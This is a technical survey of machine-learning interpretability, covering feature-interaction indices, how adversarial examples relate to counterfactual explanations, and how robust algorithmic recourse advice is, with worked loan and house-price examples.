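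Sebastian Bordt and Ulrike von Luxburg's *n*-Shapley values (2023) restore efficiency by correcting the scores of smaller groups. For pairs, they match the SHAP interaction values. Each feature's score becomes its Shapley value of 20 minus half the sum of its two pairwise scores, or 20 − 30 = −10, so it no longer shows what the feature does alone.

The Shapley-Taylor index (2020) keeps that meaning. No feature has any part of the 60 by itself, so the single scores are 0 and the three pairs share the whole amount. What it gives up is faithfulness, which Kim and Lee (2026), in *TT-FSI*, describe as the defining axiom of Faith-Shap, an index from 2023. Faith-Shap chooses the scores *I*_S that minimise

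Σ_T *w*_T (*v*(*T*) − Σ_{S⊆T, |S|≤2} *I*_S)²,

where the weights *w*_T come from the Shapley value. The scores should thus predict as closely as possible what the model returns for any group of present features.

In the example, the true effect is zero unless all three features are present. The Faith-Shap scores add up to −10 for one feature and −10 − 10 + 30 = 10 for two, while the Shapley-Taylor scores add up to 0 for one and 20 for two. Both add up to 60 for all three. With three features, the Shapley weights are equal for groups of one and two, so the squared errors can simply be added, giving 600 for Faith-Shap and 1,200 for Shapley-Taylor. The −10 for the garden improves the approximation, but it doesn't mean that a garden lowers the price.

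Faith-Shap and the *n*-Shapley values agree here only because the example is small. If the 60 required four features, the *n*-Shapley values would be −15 for each feature and 20 for each pair, while the Faith-Shap scores would be −12 and 18. Shapley-Taylor is the better choice for finding out what a feature does alone, and Faith-Shap is better for predicting what happens when some features are removed.

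### Using the network itself

The indices above need only a model's predictions. In 2018 Michael Tsang, Dehua Cheng and Yan Liu proposed finding interactions from a neural network's weights instead. Two features can interact only if some neuron receives signals from both. For each neuron in the first hidden layer, their method therefore takes the smaller of the two features' absolute weights and multiplies it by a measure of how strongly that neuron can affect the output. If a neuron has weights of 2 for income and −0.5 for debt, and its own weight in the output is 3, it adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the pair's score.

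This requires no predictions, but the ranking describes the whole network, not a single case. A high score also doesn't prove that two features interact, because the neuron just adds them if all the data fall on a straight part of its curve.

Integrated Hessians, a method from 2021, does explain single predictions. It builds on integrated gradients, which moves from the baseline *b* to the input *x* in a straight line and accumulates the gradient along the way:

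IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

Integrated Hessians treats one feature's Integrated Gradients score as a function of the input and applies Integrated Gradients a second time, to that function. This splits the score into a part from the feature itself and a part from its interaction with each other feature. The method relies on second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in piecewise linear networks, such as those using ReLU. It fails on these networks unless their activation functions are first replaced with smooth ones.

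Applying a method twice can also mix separate and joint effects, as Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, show with the function *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂². At *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, their formulas give these scores:

| Method | *x*₁ alone | *x*₂ alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value applied twice | 6.5 | 4.5 | 9 |
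| Integrated Hessians | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Meta-attribution based on integrated gradients | 2 | 0 | 18 (6 + 12) |

Integrated Hessians assigns an effect of 8 to *x*₂ on its own, although changing *x*₂ has no effect while *x*₁ is zero. Similarly, in a small network that adds integers, it assigned an effect to a minus sign on its own, although a minus sign should have none until a number follows it.

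Baniecki and colleagues trace the leak to varying both features together. Their alternative, meta-attribution, keeps one feature present and uses the Shapley value to divide its score among the others. It also gives the interaction a direction, with *x*₂ accounting for 6 of the score of *x*₁, and *x*₁ for 12 of the score of *x*₂. It works with any method that scores single features, including methods without second derivatives. The scores still depend on the baseline, however. If *x*₂ starts at 1 instead of 0, raising *x*₁ from 0 to 2 adds 4 to the prediction, not 2.

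### Too many groups to test

The number of feature groups doubles with each added feature, just as the number of groups of training examples doubles with each added example. For a general model with n features, an exact calculation takes 2ⁿ predictions, or about a million for 20 features.

Kim and Lee speed up the arithmetic that follows these predictions. Existing software for Faith-Shap builds a table with 2ⁿ rows and 2ⁿ columns, or about a trillion entries for 20 features. The correction that Faith-Shap applies to the pots depends only on the sizes of the groups of features involved, so a program can go through the features one by one and keep just two running counts. Kim and Lee write this procedure as a chain of small tensors (tables with several dimensions). It finishes in under 10 seconds for 20 features, but it still needs all million predictions as input.

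Avoiding those predictions requires assuming something about the model. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that only a few groups matter and that they are small. It explains language models by masking parts of a text, such as words or sentences, and recording how the output changes. For a model that writes answers, the output measures how likely the model still is to produce its original answer.

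SPEX represents *v* as a sum of patterns, one for each group. A group's pattern is +1 if an even number of its features is present and −1 if the number is odd. For the four house prices, the weights of the patterns are 250 for the empty group, −50 for location, −75 for size and 25 for the pair. Apart from their signs, these are the numbers in the functional ANOVA that starts from the average house. Finding them takes three steps:

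1. SPEX runs the model on batches of 256 specially chosen masks. From each batch it calculates 256 sums, each combining the weights of many groups. If few weights are large, many of these sums contain only one large weight.
2. It repeats each batch with certain features switched between present and absent. This reverses the sign of a group's weight if the group contains an odd number of the switched features. The switches follow an error-correcting code, the kind used to send messages over noisy channels, so the sequence of signs identifies the group even if some signs are wrong.
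3. It subtracts each weight it has found from the other sums that contain it. This can isolate further weights, and the search continues until it finds no more.

In a film review with the phrase "her acting never fails to impress", "never" and "fails" each get a positive score when words are scored individually. SPEX detects that the two words act as a pair. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, SPEX's highest-ranked group of three was the same three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

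Kang and colleagues also examined why GPT-4o mini (2024) gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to an altered trolley problem in which the trolley moves away from the people on the track. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, namely both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". The researchers therefore suggested that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle.

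SPEX can fail if many groups matter, and it needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduce this number in *ProxySPEX* by assuming that important groups contain important smaller groups. They checked this on samples of film reviews and captioned images by removing one member at a time from the strongest groups. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller groups were also among the strongest. Boosted trees, which add one small decision tree after another, learn such nested effects well. ProxySPEX masks inputs at random, trains boosted trees to predict the language model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 pattern weights were enough to describe the trees.

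The evidence for nesting comes from two models much smaller than current language models. The trees did poorly in simulations with groups of five features and no important smaller groups. If the trees don't predict the model's output well, the interactions are properties of the trees only.

Thies and colleagues address this problem with ProxySHAP. It also starts from a tree model, but then uses the sampled predictions to estimate the interactions in the trees' errors, and adds these to the trees' own interactions. For groups of up to *k* out of *n* features, the variance of this correction can grow in proportion to *n*^(*k*−1) divided by the number of model calls. With 100 features, the number of calls should be much larger than 100 for pairs and 10,000 for groups of three. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 features. For larger problems, the trees alone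 are often more accurate.

| Method | Number of inputs | Model calls | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor method for Faith-Shap | 8 to 20 | All 2ⁿ groups | Exact |
| SPEX | Up to about 1,000 | About 20,000 for 100 inputs | Up to 20% more faithful than single-feature scores |
| ProxySPEX | 60 to 512 | About a tenth as many as SPEX for equal fidelity | About 15 to 25% more faithful than a sparse linear model |
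| ProxySHAP | Up to thousands | 2,048 in one image-and-text example | Lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets |

For SPEX and ProxySPEX, fidelity is the share of the variation in the model's output that the recovered interactions explain when inputs are masked at random. The percentages compare methods with one another, so they don't show how much of that variation remains unexplained. Random masking removes about half of a text, and an approximation that works well on such fragments may be less accurate when only one word is missing.

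The same search works for other things that can be present or absent. Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to the training images of CIFAR-10, using 300,000 earlier training runs on random halves of the data. It found groups of very similar images whose joint influence was smaller than the sum of their separate influences. They also applied it to 96 attention heads, components that pass information between words, in an 8-billion-parameter language model. Accounting for interactions when choosing which heads to remove preserved more accuracy than scoring each head separately, although the test had only 111 questions.

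### What replaces an absent feature

A model needs a value for every feature, including absent ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three ways to fill in the absent features: with a fixed baseline, with values from the data regardless of the known features (marginal), or with values from cases that share the known features (conditional). The marginal and conditional methods are equivalent only if the features are independent.

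Suppose the data contain only small houses in bad locations and big houses in good ones, in equal numbers. The table shows *v* and the resulting interaction for a big house in a good location, without the garden.

| Absent features take | Neither known | Location known | Size known | Both known | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline (bad, small) | 150 | 200 | 250 | 400 | 100 |
| Marginal values | 275 | 300 | 325 | 400 | 50 |
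| Conditional values | 275 | 400 | 400 | 400 | −125 |

The model and the house are the same in every row, but even the sign of the interaction changes. With marginal values, the calculation includes big houses in bad locations, which the model never saw in training. With conditional values, it stays within the data, but the −125 arises because each feature gives information about the other. In *A Detailed Survey of Machine Learning Interpretability through Feature Interactions and Additive Models*, Enouen and Liu call these aims "true-to-the-model" and "true-to-the-data", and think that confusing them has caused many unnecessary debates. Neither is wrong, and Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report which one they chose. Language models have a similar problem, because text full of placeholder words is unlike ordinary writing.

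### Two meanings of a negative score

A negative interaction may mean that two features substitute for each other, or that one switches the other off. Oh (*How do features act in an individual prediction?*, 2026) points out that the score can be the same in both cases. For example, a function may have two independent yes/no features, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no", with absent features filled in from the data. An OR function returns 1 if at least one feature is "yes". When both are "yes", they substitute for each other, and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. An AND function returns 1 only if both are "yes". When the first is "yes" and the second is "no", the second switches the first off, and the interaction is 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25.

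In both cases, the first feature raises the prediction by 0.25 when it alone is known and has no effect once the second is known. In the OR function, the second feature also raises the prediction by 0.25 and so replaces the first, but in the AND function it lowers the prediction by 0.25 and so blocks the first.

Oh uses these three effects to label how each feature acts in a prediction, for example as "amplified", "redundant" (replaced) or "gated" (blocked). In tests with known answers, interaction scores alone never distinguished replacement from blocking, while the labels identified the two correctly about 75% of the time. Labels based on Shapley interaction values, together with the effect of the remaining features, were about as accurate as those from the new method. The ambiguity therefore comes from reporting only one number, and users of existing indices can resolve it without switching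 methods.

### Equally accurate models with different interactions

In the earlier data, all small houses are in bad locations and all big houses are in good ones. A model that starts at 150 and adds 125 for a good location and 125 for a big house predicts 150 and 400 for these houses, as the original model does. This model has no interaction, and its score with marginal values is 0, compared with 50 for the original. With conditional values, both models score −125, because the calculation uses only predictions for houses in the data. The scores then agree, but the additive model is assigned an interaction it doesn't have.

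*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how often SHAP scores for single features disagree between models that give the same prediction. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the rank correlation between the two models' scores was below 0.5. Models of the same type agreed more than models of different types, such as tree ensembles and linear models. Thackshanaramana attributes this gap to interactions, which trees can represent but linear models have to replace with a separate effect for each feature.

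The study doesn't measure interaction scores, and "the same prediction" means the same class, so the probabilities may differ. Even so, an interaction found in one accurate model may be missing from another. Training several types of model can reveal such a disagreement but doesn't always show which model is right. In the house example, that would require sale prices for small houses in good locations or big houses in bad ones.

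## Adversarial examples and counterfactuals compared, 2019 to 2026

Two accurate models can rely on different features, and people can't always see those features. Searching for a nearby input with a different prediction can explain a loan decision, but for a photograph the same search produces an image that looks unchanged and fools the classifier. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter and colleagues describe such an image as "a counterfactual by a different name". Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also treat adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations as formally equivalent. They attribute the difference to meaning, since people use debt as a concept but not the brightness of a single pixel.

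A list of pixel changes makes a poor explanation because individual pixels mean little to people, but that doesn't explain why such tiny changes can flip a prediction.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial changes exploit real patterns in the data. By "feature" they mean any number calculated from an input, such as how furry an animal looks. They use a correct label *y* of +1 or −1 and scale each feature *f* to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if this average stays positive after an attacker changes every input, within a limit, to make the product as small as possible.

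Suppose the product of a feature's value and the label averages 0.5 for each of two features. If an attacker can lower that product by 0.1 for the first feature and by 0.8 for the second, the averages fall to 0.4 and −0.3. The second feature is useful but non-robust, because under attack it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features, since both reduce the loss.

The most accurate classifier can depend mainly on a non-robust feature. Suppose *x*₁ averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, while *x*₂ averages 0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both are independent and normally distributed within each class. The best score is *x*₁ + 40*x*₂, which classifies 99% of cases correctly. An attacker who can move each point (*x*₁, *x*₂) by a distance of 0.2 reduces this to 9%, almost entirely by changing *x*₂. The score *x*₁ + *x*₂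 classifies only 86% of cases correctly without an attack, but 79% under the same attack.

Ilyas and colleagues proved, for a slightly simplified version of this kind of problem, that adversarial training treats every feature as more variable than it is. This mostly lowers the weight of features with little spread, such as *x*₂, and can therefore reduce accuracy.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

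To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a robust version of CIFAR-10 using an adversarially trained network. For each training image, such as a picture of a dog, they picked another training image at random and adjusted its pixels until it produced almost the same activations in the network's last hidden layer as the dog picture. They labelled the adjusted image "dog". It contains the patterns that the robust network uses to recognise dogs, while its other patterns come from the randomly chosen image and carry no information about the label. They built a non-robust version in the same way, using an ordinary network.

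| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack, distance up to 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, distance up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robust version | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, non-robust version | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

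The third network resisted many attacks without adversarial training, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. It was still much less robust than the adversarially trained network.

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used images that look mislabelled. They altered each training image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class. The network might now classify a picture of a dog as a cat, although people still see a dog. The researchers labelled that picture "cat", trained a new network only on images like this, and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels. In one version they chose the wrong class at random. In another they always used the next class in the list, so every dog received the same wrong label.

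| Network used to alter the images | Random new class | Next class | Next class, counting the next class as correct in the test too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.3% | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Adversarially trained | 25.2% | 5.8% | 65.5% |

The 43.7% accuracy is the most striking result. Guessing would get 10%, and a network that learned what people see in these images would call every dog in the test a cat. The new network instead learned something that the training images labeled "cat" share with real cats. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to non-robust cat patterns, which the small alterations added and which also occur in unaltered pictures of cats.

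The second row supports this. An adversarially trained network hardly uses non-robust patterns, so alterations designed to fool it add few of them. The new network then learned the visible content with the shifted labels, and scored 65.5% when the test labels had the same shift. The effect was larger on a nine-class selection of ImageNet photographs, where the ordinary network's alterations gave 87.9% with random classes and 64.4% with shifted ones. Ilyas and colleagues cite a finding by Gabriel Goh that visible patterns can account for a small part of the accuracy with random classes. Visible patterns can't explain the results with shifted classes, where they lead to wrong answers.

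If different networks learn the same non-robust patterns, an image that fools one should often fool another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted images. The designs that learned most from these images were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the original network.

It is less clear what the patterns consist of. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are as useful as ordinary image features, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

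Some adversarial examples don't seem to use non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that don't transfer to other networks and can't be used to train a new network to recognize the real classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. The 2019 experiments therefore show that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial examples, but not that they are the only one.

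### Other explanations

| Explanation | Why small changes can fool a model | Evidence that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Local linearity | Many small effects add up in one direction | Some adversarial examples lie where the network is not close to linear, and less linear classifiers are no more robust |
| High-dimensional geometry | For some kinds of data, any decision boundary passes close to many inputs | Adversarial training produces fairly robust classifiers on standard datasets |
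| Overfitting | The boundary tilts towards the data in directions that the training set does not constrain | Alterations made for one network teach another network the real classes |
| Limited data | Learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an accurate one | A shortage of data does not by itself explain why those alterations are informative |

The objections come from Ilyas and colleagues, who were defending their own explanation. They accept that limited data matters. In one theoretical model, a single example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but learning a robust one takes a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of input dimensions. The need for more data fits their explanation, because a network prevented from using non-robust features gets less information from each image. It also fits the success of the RobustBench model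 trained on 50 million extra images.

The classifier in the example with *x*₁ and *x*₂ is vulnerable even though it has only two inputs and is fitted to the exact distribution, so neither high dimension nor a shortage of data is necessary for vulnerability. Both could still make real networks more vulnerable.

### Superposition

A network may be able to represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of neuron outputs, which researchers call superposition. This works as long as few features are present at once, because they then disturb each other only slightly. An attacker can make the disturbances add up. If one feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 others, activating each of those 50 by 0.1 changes the first feature's value by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5.

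*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that toy networks became more vulnerable as they packed in more features per neuron, but its researchers hesitated to extend this to networks used in practice. For *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy networks to pass 100 features through 20 neurons and reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, from always to 10% of the time. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them, and an attack one-tenth the length of the input disturbed their output more. Vulnerability dipped, however, where pairs of features shared one direction with opposite signs.

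Gorton and Lewis then tested the reverse, whether making networks more robust reduces superposition. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per neuron and roughly halved the average overlap between features. However, the resulting networks were often more robust than their superposition would predict. They suspect that the arrangement of the overlaps matters too.

The evidence from real networks is weaker, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18 adversarially trained at different strengths. To estimate superposition, they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild another network's neuron outputs from a few directions at a time. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But the same result would be expected if adversarial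 vulnerability came from non-robust features. A network that no longer uses those features has fewer to store, so its lower superposition could be an effect of robustness rather than its cause.

They also counted the autoencoder's active directions. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent raised the average from 126 to 351, as expected if this attack exploits overlaps. The fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128, which suggests that some attacks work without interference at that stage.

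The mislabelled images are the hardest test for this explanation. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the alterations contain interfering combinations of useful patterns, from which another network can learn. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks of different designs learned from the same alterations, so if Gorton and Lewis are right, features would have to overlap in similar ways across those designs. Researchers could check this by comparing how features overlap in independently trained networks.

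### The true label and the nearest input

Whether a changed prediction is an error depends on the correct answer, which the search doesn't use. Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, makes this the main difference between the two:

- A counterfactual is the nearest input with a different prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.
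- An adversarial is any input within a chosen distance that has a different prediction and is misclassified.

Counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different kinds of object, because a classifier that is always right would have counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. For a picture of a 3, a counterfactual search might return a similar picture of a 9, which the classifier correctly labels "9".

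The other difference is that counterfactuals need to stay closer to the original input. An adversarial example that changes the input slightly more than necessary still works, and may even transfer better to other models, but a counterfactual that changes more than necessary can mislead. Suppose a rejected applicant needs only a higher income to be accepted, but the counterfactual also changes their gender from female to male. The applicant would then think gender contributed to the rejection, although it had no effect.

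Freiesleben also explains why the same search tends to give adversarial examples for images and sensible counterfactuals for tabular data. Training images of different classes are far apart, and they cover a tiny part of the space of possible images. A nearby image with a different prediction is therefore likely to be unlike the training data, and the network is unreliable on such images. Tabular data has fewer features with simpler relations between them, and distance measures that favour changing few features often keep those relations intact.

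### When nobody knows the true label

People can check a photograph's label by looking at it, but the true label of a loan application is harder to check. For the refused applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, the nearest approved input by summed changes has a debt of 5. That input is misclassified if a borrower with those values would default, but the lender may never have lent to one. If it has lent to several, some may have repaid and others not, in which case the values alone don't determine a true label. Under Freiesleben's definitions, an input without a true label can't be adversarial. If the input has a true label that nobody knows, it is a counterfactual, but we can't tell whether it is also an adversarial example.

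Freiesleben acknowledges this gap and suggests using causes instead of labels. Suppose a lender's model has learned that people with more pets repay more often, and an applicant falsely reports two extra pets to get the loan. If pets have no effect on repayment, the change in the model's decision is unjustified, and we can say so without knowing whether this applicant would repay.

Defining adversarial examples by misclassification works well for images, but in lending it doesn't always match what a lender would call an attack. Suppose the applicant would have repaid, so the refusal was a mistake. The false report then leads to the correct decision, so the altered input isn't misclassified and isn't adversarial by this definition, even though the applicant has deceived the lender. Freiesleben's causal proposal doesn't cover this case either, because it starts from a correctly classified input.

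### How close the two searches come

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) mathematically compared common methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples. They identified conditions under which the methods are equivalent, derived upper limits on the distance between their results, and checked these limits on real datasets.

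The loan rule shows both situations. An attack and a counterfactual search that both minimise straight-line distance change the applicant's income to 32 and debt to 6. The fast gradient sign method must change both features by the same amount, so it reaches the boundary at an income of 33.3 and a debt of 6.7, about 1.5 away from the first result. A limit on this distance shows how similar the results of two methods are. It doesn't conflict with Freiesleben's argument, because two methods can return the same input whether or not its new label is correct.

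### Robust models and their counterfactuals

If adversarial training makes a model rely less on patterns that people can't see, the model's counterfactuals should change things that people can see. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 paper by Augustin, Meinke and Hein as evidence that more robust models tend to have more meaningful counterfactuals.

The example with *x*₁ and *x*₂ shows how this can happen. For a typical case with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0.1, the smallest change that flips the most accurate classifier's prediction has size 0.125, and nearly all of it is in *x*₂. For a classifier that weights both features equally, the smallest such change has size 0.78 and lowers each feature by 0.55. People who can see only *x*₁ would see a difference only in the second counterfactual.

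Altmeyer and colleagues build counterfactuals into training itself. Their method repeats these steps:

1. It picks random training cases, chooses a different target class for each, and searches for counterfactuals with gradient steps.
2. During each search, it saves the most strongly changed input in which no feature has moved by more than a set limit. It trains the network to keep the original label for this input, as in adversarial training.
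3. It compares each finished counterfactual with an actual case from the target class. Training raises the network's score for the actual case and lowers its score for the counterfactual, and these two effects balance out as counterfactuals become more like actual cases.
4. It combines both with the ordinary loss and a penalty that keeps the scores from growing too large.

If age counts as unchangeable, the method copies the counterfactual's age into the actual case before the comparison in step 3. The network therefore isn't penalised for a difference in age and has to make counterfactuals realistic through other features, which should make it relatively less sensitive to age. Altmeyer and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers under certain assumptions about the data.

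They compared the method with ordinary training of the same kind of network on nine datasets, four of them artificial. The table shows the results for the other five. Implausibility is the average distance between the counterfactuals and actual cases of the target class, and cost is the distance from the original input to the counterfactual when some features can't change.

| Dataset | Implausibility | Cost |
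|---|---|---|
| California housing | 11% lower | 44% lower |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11% lower | 66% lower |
| Credit card default | 10% lower | 18% higher |
| Adult income | No significant change | No significant change |
| MNIST digits | 6% lower | 35% higher |

The change needed to reach a counterfactual shrank by about 18% on average across all nine datasets, but it grew significantly on two of them. Altmeyer and colleagues think that more realistic counterfactuals require larger changes in these cases. On MNIST, small adversarial changes easily flipped the ordinary network's prediction, so its counterfactuals were close to the original inputs but poor. The explanation for the decreases is incomplete. On Give Me Some Credit, where the needed change shrank most, the network's median sensitivity to age rose from 0.16 to 0.71, although protecting age should have lowered it.

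Altmeyer and colleagues also report that resistance to attacks improved on all the datasets. To achieve this, they set Freiesleben's distinction aside and treat every sufficiently small change as adversarial, whatever the true label of the changed input. This is reasonable for images, but for an applicant just below the threshold, paying off a little debt may be a good reason to change the decision, and step 2 trains the network to ignore it.

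### Improving the outcome or only the prediction

A person can also make a realistic change that flips the model's decision without changing the real-world outcome. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the underlying situation changes.

Suppose the lender's score is 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt + 0.5 × pets − 2, and our applicant has an income of 30, a debt of 10 and no pets. Pets have no effect on repayment, and the lender doesn't ask about rent.

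| Action | Score | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 60% |
| Get two pets | 0 | 60% |
| Pay off 5 of debt | 0 | 80% |
| Move to a cheaper flat | −1 | 80% |

The applicant who really gets two pets hasn't lied but has still gamed the model. Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse doesn't prevent this, because it finds the easiest action that leads to a positive prediction. If getting two pets is easier than paying off 5 of debt, it recommends the pets. The lender then takes on a borrower who is as likely to default as before, and the applicant may end up with a debt they can't repay.

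Improvement-focused recourse selects the easiest action that leads to a good outcome with high probability. With a target of 80%, it rules out the pets and recommends paying off debt or moving. But moving doesn't change the score, so the lender would still refuse an applicant who only moved. König and colleagues therefore also use causal knowledge to design decision systems that predict accurately both before and after people act on the advice. With such a system, a guarantee that applicants will improve also guarantees that they will be accepted.

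Both guarantees require correct causal knowledge. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) describes two versions of the method. One estimates how an action affects the individual and requires a complete structural causal model. The other requires only a graph of which variables affect which, but it uses average effects, which are less accurate for an individual. For example, moving to a cheaper flat may raise the chance of repayment for most applicants but not for one who spends the savings on something else.

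## How well counterfactual explanations hold up, 2020 to 2026

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 (in thousands), and correctly explains that an income of 32 and a debt of 6 would have been enough. A year later, the applicant has reached both figures, but the lender has retrained its model on newer data, which moved the constant in the loan rule from −2 to −2.1. The new model gives a score of 3.2 − 1.2 − 2.1 = −0.1, so the lender refuses again.

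### Advice that expires

Ferrario and Loi call this an "unfortunate counterfactual event", according to *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023). In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020), Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju measured how often it happens. They trained a model on one sample of data and computed recourse, or advice on how to get a different decision, for everyone it refused. They then trained a second model with the same settings on another sample and counted how much of the advice no longer worked. The second sample came from a later period or a different place, or contained corrections to the first. In data on criminal justice, education and credit scoring, all three kinds of change invalidated some of the advice, including advice from causal methods.

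Rawal and colleagues also prove that suggestions that are easier to follow are, on average, at least as likely to fail as harder ones. The proof assumes that shifts of the decision boundary in the two directions cancel out on average. Of two suggestions for the same person, the easier one tends to lie closer to the boundary, so a random shift is more likely to leave it on the wrong side. Methods that search for the easiest change therefore favour the suggestions most likely to fail.

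If a linear model's boundary moves a distance δ further away without tilting, the probability of failure is

1 − e^(−ρδ),

where 1/ρ is the average distance by which suggestions overshoot the old boundary. If they overshoot by 0.5 on average and the boundary moves by 0.1, 18% of them fail. If they overshoot by only 0.1, 63% fail. The formula assumes that the search is equally likely to stop at every step past the boundary, which actual search methods need not satisfy.

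Advice can also stop working even if the model stays the same. *Setting the Right Expectations* examines recourse over time when many people seek a limited resource. If a lender can fund only its 100 highest-scoring applicants, the score needed for a loan rises as other applicants follow their advice.

Ferrario and Loi propose adding counterfactuals to the training data, so that they are more likely to remain valid after the model is retrained. A lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period, but it would then have to lend to some people who its newest model predicts will default.

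### Paying for a margin

Another response is to give advice that survives a certain amount of change. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduces a method called ROAR, which looks for an input *x*′ that solves

min over *x*′, max over Δ, of loss(*f*(θ + Δ, *x*′), approval) + λ*d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here Δ is a change to the parameters θ within a chosen limit, and λ sets the weight of the distance. This has the same structure as adversarial training, except that the worst case is a change to the model rather than to the input.

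The table shows what this protection costs our applicant under the loan rule, using straight-line distance.

| Changes to the rule that the advice survives | Suggested income | Suggested debt | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 6.0 | 4.47 |
| Constant falls by up to 0.1 | 32.2 | 5.6 | 4.92 |
| Constant changes by up to 0.1 and each coefficient by up to 0.01 | 32.6 | 4.0 | 6.57 |

Protecting against the small changes in the last row makes the advice 47% more demanding. The applicant has to meet the extra demand even if the model never changes.

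For neural networks, ROAR relies on a linear approximation around the input, so it gives no guarantee. In 2023, Junqi Jiang and colleagues proposed a check that does give one. It replaces every weight in the network with an interval, such as 0.09 to 0.11 for a weight of 0.1, and calculates the lowest output that the intervals allow. If even that output means approval, every network with weights inside the intervals approves the input. The calculated range is usually wider than the true one, so the check can reject safe advice.

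Limits on parameters don't suit tree ensembles, because retraining can change the tests that make up the trees. RobX, which Sanghamitra Dutta and colleagues published in 2022, instead samples many inputs close to a suggestion. It looks for suggestions where the model's output on these nearby inputs is high and varies little, on the assumption that a retrained ensemble is likely to classify them the same way.

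### When accurate models disagree

A lender may have several equally accurate models even before any retraining. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, credit the statistician Leo Breiman with naming this the "Rashomon effect". They see it as an opportunity, because a developer can choose the fairest or simplest of the accurate models. But it creates a difficulty for refused applicants, because the advice they get depends on which model the developer chooses.

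Suppose a second model approves a loan when 0.2 × income − 0.1 × debt − 6 ≥ 0. It also gives our applicant a score of −1, but its nearest approved input is an income of 34 and a debt of 8, while the original rule's is 32 and 6. Each model rejects the other's suggestion with a score of −0.2. Both approve an income of about 33.3 and a debt of about 6.7, which is 4.71 from the applicant's current values instead of 4.47.

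With more models and more features, it may be hard to find an input that satisfies every model. Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, trained 150 neural networks on each of three datasets about loans, credit risk and reoffending. They drew sets of 10, 20 or 30 networks, let each set decide by majority vote, and generated one counterfactual per network. Almost every time, at least one of the counterfactuals from the majority failed on another network in the majority. When the researchers kept only counterfactuals that worked for the whole majority, up to 70% of the test inputs had none left.

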